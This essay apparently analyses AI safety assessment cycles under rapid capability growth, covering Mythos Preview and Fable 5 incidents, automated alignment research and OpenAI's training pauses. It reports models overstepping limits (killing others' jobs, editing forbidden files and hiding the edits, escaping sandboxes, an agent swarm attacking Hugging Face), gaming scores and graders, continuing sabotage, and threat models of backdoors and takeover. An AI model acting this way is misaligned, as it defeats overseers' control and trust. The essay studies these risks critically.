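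A longer test in a realistic sandbox probably could have found this first. OpenAI's existing tests were designed for models that stopped sooner, and a ten-minute test can't reveal a flaw that takes the model an hour to find. The company found that better results on the incident-based tests also led to safer behaviour in real use, which is good evidence that these tests measure something real. They offer less assurance about situations unlike the ones replayed.

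### Six weeks inside Anthropic, then a guest list

Anthropic tried to catch such problems in Mythos Preview before its staff began using the model widely. It kept the model out of its coding tools for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick assessments, including attempts to persuade the model to steal its own weights and a replay of a week of real coding requests from staff. The team found no sign of coherent misaligned goals, and the model went into wide internal use on 24 February 2026.

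The most worrying behaviour appeared only after that. By 7 April, six weeks later, Anthropic had counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, it shut down similar jobs belonging to every other user. In another incident, the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then kept its edits out of the change history. Anthropic adjusted the training at several points in response and did not see equally severe misbehaviour from the final version.

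Anthropic gives reasons for the miss that apply to any short check. Very long work sessions are hard to simulate with an automated tester. The worst behaviour is rare, so finding it takes many transcripts, and a small group of testers can't produce the variety of a whole company's work. The 24-hour limit also encouraged the team to look for blatant failures. But during training, the model had tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes, and Anthropic had noticed similar shortcuts without knowing whether they would carry over to real use. Better tests might therefore have found some of this behaviour, though they might not have shown how severe it was.

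Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date, but also riskier than earlier models, because staff gave it more freedom and its rare mistakes did more damage. If failures become half as frequent but each does three times the harm, expected harm rises by half. A falling failure rate is therefore poor evidence that the next stage of release is safe.

Anthropic then chose a limited release because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 further organisations with access. They were to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers could use other developers' models to find them. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, quotes the company's plan to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model before releasing models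 of this class more widely.

The partners quickly learned a lot about their software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, over 200 a day since the launch. By then, the bottleneck was how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them. Even so, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join.

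Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objects that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to check its claims. He also denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Britain's AISI did measure a large improvement in the model's ability to carry out attacks, but that is a different skill from finding flaws. A disadvantage of restricted release is that fewer people have the access they would need to contradict the developer.

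The restriction also failed on the first day, letting in users whose access the developer could not withdraw until it knew about them. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group got in through a contractor's environment after guessing the model's web address. On 23 April, more than two weeks later, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the group still had access, though it had not used the model for attacks.

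### Fable 5's 18 days offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June 2026, but gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that on Friday the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

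The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, about 18 days after going offline.

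Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor. It says several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It also says it had set Fable 5's filters to block many harmless requests so that someone who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. This is the company's own account, and it had an obvious interest in the bypass being judged minor. Anthropic adds that researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

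More outside attacks before launch could well have found the bypass, since it required only a certain way of prompting. But Anthropic had expected people to find some jailbreaks. The bigger problem was that the parties had not agreed on how bad a jailbreak has to be before a model is taken offline, and no test could have settled that. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work they take to use, and how easily others could find them. A drawback of its new classifier is that it interrupts routine coding more often.

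### Failures that nobody gets to learn from

In all four cases, somebody noticed the failure within days or weeks, and the developer still controlled the model. Critics of iterative safety argue that the failures most worth preventing won't be like this.

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth argues that AI safety research should focus on the cases where iterative design breaks down. Engineers in most fields are good at trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and improving it. If the same method works for AI safety, humanity will probably be fine, so disasters are concentrated in the cases where it fails. The two best-known causes of failure are a very fast rise in capability and a model that deceives its developers, and Wentworth adds some more ordinary ones.

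Training on human approval rewards answers that look good to the person judging them, including answers whose faults are well hidden. The GPT-4o update was a mild example, since users' ratings probably helped make the model worse, but the fault was obvious once people looked for it. A model that learned to write convincing but subtly wrong safety research would be much harder to catch.

Gradual release can also reveal a problem too late when nobody thinks to ask about it. In Wentworth's example, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator. The design works, but it is also easy to turn into a bomb, which the user never asked about. The model has not lied, and the generator passes every test. The design may spread across the internet before anyone notices the problem, and then nobody can withdraw it.

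Some harm appears only long after its cause. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) includes two examples of this in its threat model for Mythos Preview. A model might hide a back door in the company's code for a later model to use, or tamper with the data used to train its successors. In either case, staff could widen the release at every stage without seeing anything wrong. Accidents can also go unnoticed for a while. Anthropic knew of four cases in which misconfigured hacking tests had connected its models to the real internet. It used Claude to search back through 9.2 million flagged transcripts for similar cases and found no others as severe.

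Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is unaligned. All their earlier experience comes from systems too weak to do that. A weak system with bad aims may have good reason to behave well, because an attempt to cause harm would fail and its developers would retrain it. It would lose that reason once it could succeed, so its bad behaviour would first appear when developers could no longer use what they observed to correct it.

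### Warnings, staged emergencies and Carlsmith's analysis

One reply is that smaller failures will come first. A model that hides bad aims until it can win has to hide them well in every one of millions of conversations, and models can probably misbehave before they can do that. Anthropic applies this argument to its own models. It believes Claude Opus 4.6 and its predecessors could not have reliably concealed coherent bad goals, so it counts years of use without signs of such goals as evidence that its training does not tend to produce them.

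The incidents of 2026 give this reply some support. When Mythos Preview tried to get around restrictions, its detected attempts were never subtle and often failed. Developers were warned about models that break out of sandboxes, and they acted on the warning. But these models were taking shortcuts on assigned tasks and had no larger plan to protect, so their clumsiness is weak evidence about how a model with such a plan would behave. Anthropic concedes that a model might decide it can't risk being caught, and avoid any noticeable misconduct even through months of public use. Anthropic also gives its record with past models less weight than before, because Mythos Preview was a bigger step up from its predecessor than earlier models had been.

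Developers can also simulate dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to occur. In one external test of Mythos Preview, evaluators gave the model a record in which it appeared to have already begun sabotaging its safeguards. The model was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue the sabotage. Ordinary use would rarely have revealed this, because the model rarely starts such sabotage by itself.

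Anthropic has also tried to train misaligned models on purpose, to see how easily its methods could produce one by accident. It succeeded, but small changes to its normal training did not readily lead to coherent or subtle misalignment. These experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which are much weaker than Mythos Preview, and the company says this greatly limits what it can conclude. Any stress test on a weaker model has the same problem, but the strongest model may recognise that it is being tested.

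In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith ties Yudkowsky's phrase to the first moment when AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried. He distinguishes cases where a single system could do it alone, where a group of systems could do it by cooperating, and where many systems might each seek power around the same time without any agreement between them.

This distinction matters because developers may be able to avoid some of these situations. Carlsmith thinks it is both plausible and worthwhile to ensure that no single AI is ever in a position to take over. Limits on access, independent monitors and good security all help. Avoiding situations in which a group of AIs could take over is much harder while very capable agents are running throughout the economy, and harder still if those agents are copies of one model, because they would tend to share the same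 faults.

His analysis weakens the idea that one unavoidable test must decide everything. But developers still can't use gradual release to observe what a system would do with power it has never had. The argument for safety at that point has to rest on something else, such as limits that hold even if the model is hostile.

### What short timescales do to the objection

Fast progress affects how well defended the world is when a failure happens, but not how permanent the failure is. A pathogen that escapes is just as hard to recall when progress is slow. Glasswing's partners found flaws faster than people could patch them, so more of those flaws will still be open if attackers get similar models sooner.

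Delay is a much bigger problem when capabilities grow quickly. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows almost sevenfold during a gap like the eleven-month one in Anthropic's classifiers. By the end of that gap, the developer is learning about a model that is several generations old.

Faster capability gains also shorten the period in which small failures can serve as warnings. Suppose models begin to make visible attempts at some dangerous behaviour when they have a quarter of the capability they need to succeed. The warning period then lasts two doublings, as a fourfold safety buffer would, which is eight months if capability doubles every four months and 178 days if it doubles every 89 days. If the attempts occur once in a million uses and monitoring catches half of them, the developer needs six million uses for a 95% chance of detecting at least one. At a million uses a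 month, this takes six months. That leaves two months to respond at the slower pace, but at the faster pace the warning period ends a few days before the developer has enough data.

Even this assumes that the developer can combine evidence from successive models. If each new model is different enough to need its own record, the count of uses restarts at every release. Releasing models twice as often then halves the uses each one collects, which doubles the upper bound on the failure rate even though no failures have occurred.

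Whether models hide their aims depends on how they are trained, so a shorter timescale does not directly make them more likely to do so. But it leaves developers little time to build a record of the new model's behavior, which encourages them to rely on the records of earlier models. Those records are less informative about the new model if each model is also a larger step up in capability from the last.

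A developer can make up for lost time by releasing more widely. Six times as many users would produce the six million uses in a month, but also six times as many dangerous attempts each month, and the monitors would miss half of them. A wider release therefore only makes sense while those attempts still fail.

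## How far AI labour can shorten the cycle

A developer with too little time to learn from each model can try to do more safety work in the time it has. The extra labour would have to come from the AI systems that are speeding up the rest of its research. Google DeepMind's plan relies on AI labour of this kind. Shah and colleagues believe AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the thinking in AI safety, because people could not otherwise keep pace.

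They also write that automating safety research is not the main aim of their approach. When Filan asked about the apparent contradiction, Albanie replied that the company currently spreads its effort over several approaches, but would concentrate on automated safety research if progress accelerated sharply.

### Progress measured in labour

If approximate continuity holds, a sudden jump in capability over calendar time comes from a sudden increase in research effort. Shah and colleagues expect AI to increase safety effort too, so the jump would look closer to trend if capability were plotted against the labour spent analysing and preparing for it.

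A small formula shows why this could work. Suppose capability doubles with every W units of capability research, and a company gives a share q of all its research labour to safety. The safety labour available for each doubling is:

W × q / (1 − q)

It includes neither time nor total labour. If q is 10%, safety gets one-ninth of W per doubling, whether the doubling takes four months or four days.

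But safety's share of the work must not fall. If AI makes capability researchers ten times as productive and safety researchers only four times, safety work per doubling falls by 60%. The formula also assumes that only labour limits safety work, so it ignores any step that takes a month however many agents are available. It counts hours of work, whether or not the results are correct.

### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

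The best evidence that AI can do useful safety work comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In it, researchers at Anthropic and Berkeley asked Claude Opus 4.8 to train small open-weight models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks.

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, described it in a short paper, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate evaluator scored the result and posted it to all five agents. The agents could not copy a stronger model's answers and never saw the test questions.

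The score came from three to five benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap to a perfect result the method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Raising a score from 40% to 70%, for example, closes half the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean across benchmarks, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero. A method was disqualified if it significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

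On all ten failures, the best-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a further benchmark hidden from the agents. The methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they nearly always reduced bad behaviour in Petri, an automated auditing tool that runs a model through simulated multi-turn scenarios. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark, however, the improvement did not generalise, so people have to supply several good tests of a failure before this kind of automation works.

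The check for damaged abilities is less reliable. It uses parts of three public tests, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Stanford HAI cites a review that found 42% of GSM8K's questions invalid. These flaws affect the model's scores equally before and after training, but they leave fewer useful questions for detecting a loss.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on at least one of the failures. These researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

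Chen and colleagues do not call this a direct comparison, because the humans submitted one-shot proposals and never saw how they scored. The agents could try a method, see which benchmark had failed to improve, and try again. This feedback matters a great deal when a single benchmark that fails to improve reduces the whole score to zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero.

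The AI result was also the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and random error in the scores had a standard deviation of three points, the highest-scoring method would appear about eight points better than it was. The best human result was chosen from only about four ideas per failure, so this effect would inflate it less. The held-out benchmark and Petri show that the AI improvements were real, but the size of the AI's lead over people is much less certain.

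Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. At roughly $4 an hour per agent, not counting chips, five agents working for 48 hours cost less than $1,000. Skilled labour may therefore soon stop being the main limit for failures that people can already measure well.

### An older model trains a newer one

A second experiment by Chen and colleagues was closer to what a developer would need in a fast-moving cycle. They had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8. This version had received some alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual programme. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best used only about 2,400 examples and brought the model's alignment score in Petri to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

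Sixty hours is short enough to fit into almost any assessment cycle. But this time Petri was both the optimisation target and the test, so the 65% partly measures how well Sonnet 5 learned to score well on Petri. The 65% also covers only the ten chosen failures. The two models are only two points apart on Epoch's index, which is about six weeks of progress at the recent pace. In a four-month cycle, the assistant would have to align a successor more than five points ahead of it.

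### The same model on questions without a score

Opus 4.8 did much worse when nobody gave it a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an agent running Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles what it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for the conference.

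The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. This surprised the team's experts, since nine of the eleven who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. Both papers were still clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to those of the human authors, but gave up on them after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both spent less than half their budget for model use. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced nearly all the same failures.

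Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The graders might also have favoured their own approach to the question. But the reviews describe conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, which is hard to explain as a matter of taste.

These results agree with Chen's. The agents do well when someone else has already defined success, but badly when they have to define it themselves. An assessment cycle contains both kinds of work. Retraining a model against a known jailbreak and retesting it has a clear score, but there is no such score for working out which new danger to test for or whether a test resembles real use. METR's finding that none of the evaluations models designed for it were useful is consistent with this.

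Safety's share of labour may therefore shrink even if managers keep the budget constant. Kirgis and colleagues caution that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development needs open-ended research and how much consists of improving scores on known metrics. If capability research mostly consists of improving such scores and safety research does not, today's agents will speed up capability research more. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to obtain.

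### Twice as much code for each reviewer

When AI produces more work, people have more to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for approval). The company reached its target after ten months, with monthly pull requests per active developer rising from 21.2 to 44.3.

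Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mainly by handing reviews to AI:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

On these figures, people commented on about 1.7 times as many changes as before, but the number of changes that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval.

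He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, but they warn that this measure misses many defects. The rollout was also not randomised. The company was unusually keen on AI, so its productivity gain is probably near the upper end of what to expect. In a safety team, a missed error could take much longer to show up than a bug in customer software.

AI developers have the same bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic. The company recognised this as a case of Amdahl's law, a formula from computing for how much a whole process speeds up when only part of it gets faster.

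### The limit on the speed-up

Let s be the fraction of the assessment cycle that AI cannot accelerate, and let the rest run a times as fast. The whole cycle then speeds up by a factor of:

gain = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/a)

In a 12-week cycle with three fixed weeks, s is 0.25. If AI makes the other nine weeks' work ten times as fast, that work takes 0.9 weeks and the whole cycle takes 3.9, which is about 3.1 times as fast as before. If AI makes the same work a hundred times as fast, the cycle still takes about 3.1 weeks, and no amount of AI labour can bring it below three.

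To keep the same safety buffer when progress becomes p times as fast, the developer has to make the cycle p times as short. Setting the gain equal to p gives the speed-up this requires:

a = (1 − s) / (1/p − s)

For the 12-week cycle, the results are as follows.

| Progress speeds up | Cycle has to take | The other nine weeks' work has to speed up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 8 weeks | 1.8-fold |
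| 1.9-fold | 6.3 weeks | 2.7-fold |
| 3-fold | 4 weeks | 9-fold |
| 4-fold | 3 weeks | No finite speed-up is enough |

The second row uses the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic. The 2.7-fold speed-up it requires seems achievable for automated tests and retraining. The required speed-up rises steeply as progress accelerates further, so a developer that copes well when the pace of progress doubles could fail to keep up when it quadruples.

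The best defence of Google DeepMind's argument is that capability research also has fixed parts, such as training runs and the wait for new chips. If capability research and the assessment cycle had the same fixed share, and AI sped up the rest of each equally, the amount of progress per cycle would not change. But suppose a tenth of capability research is fixed and a quarter of the assessment cycle is. If AI made everything else ten times as fast, capability research would become 5.3 times as fast and the cycle only 3.1 times. Each cycle would then have to cover 1.7 times as much progress as before. If the time horizon originally doubled every four months and the cycle originally took 12 weeks, the buffer would have to grow from 1.6-fold to 2.3-fold, before any margin for error.

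### What stays fixed

Three fixed weeks is an optimistic figure for a thorough assessment, because several of its steps depend on things other than the supply of AI labour:

- Outside reviewers need time to obtain access, read the evidence and question the developer. The 30 days that Anthropic gives them already exceed the three weeks in the example.
- Physical experiments, such as the laboratory trial of AI help for novices, run at the speed of cells, equipment and participants.
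- Long training runs and long tasks have to finish before anyone can see what the model does. Chen's agents spent at most about an hour and a half on each of their 150 attempts. If each attempt had taken two days, the same search would have lasted two months.
- Accountable decisions need a person who has understood the evidence and can answer for the result. Executives can decide in an afternoon, but only after somebody has prepared a case that they can follow.

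When a step such as outside review takes a fixed amount of time, it can fall behind a fast release schedule. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assesses a report on Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and explicitly does not apply to Claude Mythos Preview. By the time METR published it in May, Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for more than two months.

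The formula assumes that the steps run one after another, so developers can get below its limit by overlapping them. If outside reviewers read evidence while automated tests are still running, part of their three weeks no longer adds to the cycle. Embedded assessors make this easier. The saving is smaller if a late result changes evidence the reviewers have already read.

AI labour can also lengthen the steps it does not speed up. If two of the three fixed weeks are spent reading results, and the agents produce twice as many results, reading them takes four weeks. The cycle then grows from 3.9 weeks to 5.9 unless the developer hires more readers or leaves some results unread.

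### When the checker shares the faults

If people cannot read everything, AI has to check some of its own work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) describes three ways automated alignment research could fail. The AI could sabotage it. The researchers could find no solution, but they would at least know they had failed. Or the results could look convincing but contain critical errors that neither people nor AI had noticed, and the developer would go ahead with false confidence.

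The last of these can happen without bad intent. Kirgis's team found no significant cheating by its agents, but one tested a handful of signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no working signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". An agent that tried a few jailbreaks and declared a model secure would be making the same mistake. Nguyen could see the error because he had spent months on the question, but nobody will have had that long to study a failure that appeared last week.

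Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In other cases, it imitated the format of a benchmark or misdescribed a forbidden plan. None of the methods the team reported came from these attempts.

But Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed the suspected cheating, so the 2.4% would exclude any cheating it doesn't recognise. The experiment's strongest protection required no judgement from the model, because the operating system blocked the agents from accessing the held-out test data. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

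Extra AI checkers help less than one might expect, because their criticisms overlap. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a study in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two humans and 5.1% for a human and an AI. This overlap makes it more likely that AI reviewers also miss the same problems, though it doesn't prove that they do.

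Shared blind spots quickly become the main problem. Suppose each checker misses 10% of errors. Three independent checkers would all miss only 0.1% of errors. If half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot common to all three, they would all miss about 5%, which is fifty times as many. Adding a hundred more copies would hardly reduce that figure.

The problem may grow when each model helps to align the next. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's concern that rare cases of misalignment could compound in this way, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". Suppose each hand-over carries a 2% chance of passing on a serious fault that nobody notices. The chance of this happening at least once in a year is then about 6% with three hand-overs and 22% with twelve. Shorter steps between models should make each hand-over safer, since a successor that closely resembles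 its predecessor is easier to check. But each hand-over would have to be four times as safe to keep the yearly risk the same, and it is unknown whether shorter steps would achieve that.

### What people would still have to check

Some researchers would keep the central judgement with people. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) drew up the recommendations in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* after a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, industry, civil society and policymaking. They argue that by the time AI automates most of a company's research, its staff should thoroughly understand how the company trains and tests its models and why it considers them safe. They also argue that the company should not rely on AI to assess safety evidence unless it has a compelling reason to trust that AI.

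This is a sound rule for a release decision, but it puts human reading time back into the fixed part of the cycle. Developers can reduce that time by making evidence easier to check. Chen's agents had to write down each method before seeing its result, and a monitor rejected any paper that did not match the code. Without these papers, a person would have to reconstruct each method from its code. At half an hour per paper, reading all 1,601 would take 20 working weeks, while the ten winning ones would take five hours.

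People can also check a random sample. If they repeat 60 results and find no errors, the 3/n rule for rare failures puts the overall error rate below about 5%. This bound is the same whether the agents produced a thousand results or a million, so the human workload need not grow with the AI's output. However, a sample reveals little about any single result, and the case for a release may rest on just one, so people should check the decisive results in full and sample the rest. The company needs to choose the decisive results before it is under pressure to release, much as He and colleagues advise software firms to decide in advance which changes can go through without human review.

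Sampling works only if the person would recognise an error. To make this more likely, Shah and colleagues propose amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work they could not evaluate well alone. For example, an AI critic might point to the one assumption on which a long argument depends. This could save a lot of time, but a critic that shares the researcher's blind spot will direct people's attention away from the error.

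Mixed teams of humans and AIs seem the most promising arrangement at present. In the study of reviews of scientific papers, AI reviewers' additional points were correct 81.8% of the time, and replacing one human reviewer with an AI barely reduced the variety of criticisms. But three AI reviewers found only about half of the specific criticisms that a panel of three humans made.

A trial at the AI conference AAAI-26 had similar results. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 53.9% of the authors and reviewers who responded found the AI reviews useful, but 49.4% thought the reviews missed points that a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% reported that an AI review had changed their view of a paper. These are opinions, not measured error rates, and people may have been slow to change their minds even when the AI was right.

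Developers can also test their AI checkers directly. In research on AI control, which aims to keep a model safe to use even if it is misaligned, researchers measure how often a monitor catches a model playing a saboteur. A developer could use that detection rate to decide how much human checking to keep. The rate applies only to the kinds of sabotage the researchers thought to simulate, and each new generation of models needs its own test.

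All these arrangements need people who already understand the systems well enough to question the results. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most of the safety practices they recommend take more than two years to prepare.

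## Stopping when the checks fall behind

A developer that has not made those preparations may be unable to finish its checks before the next large gain in capability, in which case its remaining option is to delay the gain. In an early version of its comparison of safety policies, METR found that the policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if a developer's mitigations are too weak for the risk. Google DeepMind's research plan calls for a halt in the same situation.

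Suppose a developer's safety buffer covers one doubling of capability, an assessment cycle takes L weeks, and capability doubles every G weeks. If L is greater than G, the developer has to hold capability constant for L − G weeks in every cycle. With a 17-week cycle and a four-month doubling time, it does not need to stop. If progress became 1.9 times as fast, the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic, capability would double in about nine weeks and the developer would have to stop for the other eight weeks of each cycle.

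A single two-week pause gives engineers time to repair a safeguard, but it can't make up for a cycle of safety checks that is too slow every time. The developer would have to shorten the cycle or keep slowing development for as long as the checks lag behind capability gains.

### What a developer can stop

The word "pause" can describe anything from a late product launch to a halt in all frontier development.

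| What stops | What can continue | Main cost | Evidence needed to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| A release | Internal use and further training | Lost revenue, and less evidence from real users | Safeguards against misuse hold up under attack |
| Internal use | Use of older models | Staff lose their best tool | Monitors catch bad behaviour on real tasks in time to stop it |
| A training run | Use of finished models, and small experiments | A later model, and idle chips | Engineers have fixed the fault, and the training environment can hold a model that tries to get out |
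| A whole programme | Safety research and existing products | Possibly the company's place among its competitors | The company can train and contain the next generation safely |

Withholding a release protects the public from misuse, but it does little to slow progress, because the company's staff keep the model and can use it to build the next one. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk of xAI also thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. METR attributes the acceleration at Anthropic to unreleased models, so stopping only releases would not remove its main cause.

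Stopping internal use does weaken this feedback. The stop can be quick and narrow, as when OpenAI withdrew the long-running model whose misbehaviour it disclosed in July. But safety researchers also lose access to the model, unless the company makes an exception for them.

Stopping a training run or a whole programme is a bigger setback for a company because its competitors keep going. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by 8% in two weeks and 27% in six, so a company that stops for that long falls behind by roughly that much.

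### OpenAI's two training pauses

OpenAI's first pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face. METR's August investigation found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents taking the hacking test had joined the attack. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes agents that sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded them. He accepts that the attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he worries that a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could have been catastrophic. In September he thought that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

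Mowshowitz points out in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that before the break-in, OpenAI had trained models for months with access to what amounted to a shared message board, and that the company discovered the access only afterward.

ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported the first pause on 18 August. The pause lasted two weeks and covered the reinforcement learning that prepares OpenAI's latest models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

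Sources disagree about what triggered the next pause, and when. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that a model gained unauthorised internet access on 20 September and that training then stopped for the rest of the month. EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* dates the same incident to 2 September, probably a typing error for the 20th, since a stop of four weeks would be too long to describe as the rest of the month. Counted from 20 September, the pause lasted 11 days, until OpenAI resumed training on 1 October.

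KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to a different problem, agents' probing of government sites. The accounts are compatible because OpenAI disclosed the probing only hours before news of the pause. This pause was broader than the one in August because it also covered evaluations and internal use of the most capable models.

### Did the stops come before the harm?

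On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was also shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed that over the summer it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had reported that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

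| Date of announcement or report | What stopped | How long | Before or after harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August, OpenAI | Reinforcement learning of its latest models for release | Two weeks, with the largest run held until 28 August | After the attack on Hugging Face |
| 31 August, Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks | After its models breached three organisations |
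| 25 September, OpenAI | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | After a model gained limited internet access |
| 28 September, OpenAI | Planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Before |
| 30 November, Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Before |

Only the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra followed the assessment cycle developers describe, in which a company holds back a model that fails a test. Incidents prompted OpenAI's other stops. Each incident did little damage, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

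OpenAI's August repairs were evidently incomplete, because the next incident came only 23 days after the company restarted its largest run. It responded much faster in September, though. After the July attack, it had taken a week to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. This time, it contained the incident and announced a broad stop within five days.

### What OpenAI checked before it restarted

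Before resuming training on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. One was in a compression tool that many other organisations use, so the exercise also improved security outside OpenAI.

EdexLive reports that OpenAI also adopted a stricter rule, under which the limits on what an agent can reach must hold even against sustained and sophisticated attempts by the agent to get past them. This is a better standard for a restart than fixing the last fault, because the next model may exploit a different one. OpenAI will also train its most advanced models without live internet access until its safeguards justify reconnecting them.

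That restriction makes it harder to train models to browse, since they learn by browsing. InfoCom describes OpenAI's substitute, a large indexed collection of stored web pages along with simulated online environments. Steven Adler had warned that cutting whole data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them. He also doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company that did this alone. OpenAI avoided much of that burden by isolating the training environments instead of the buildings. It was not acting alone either, since Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement.

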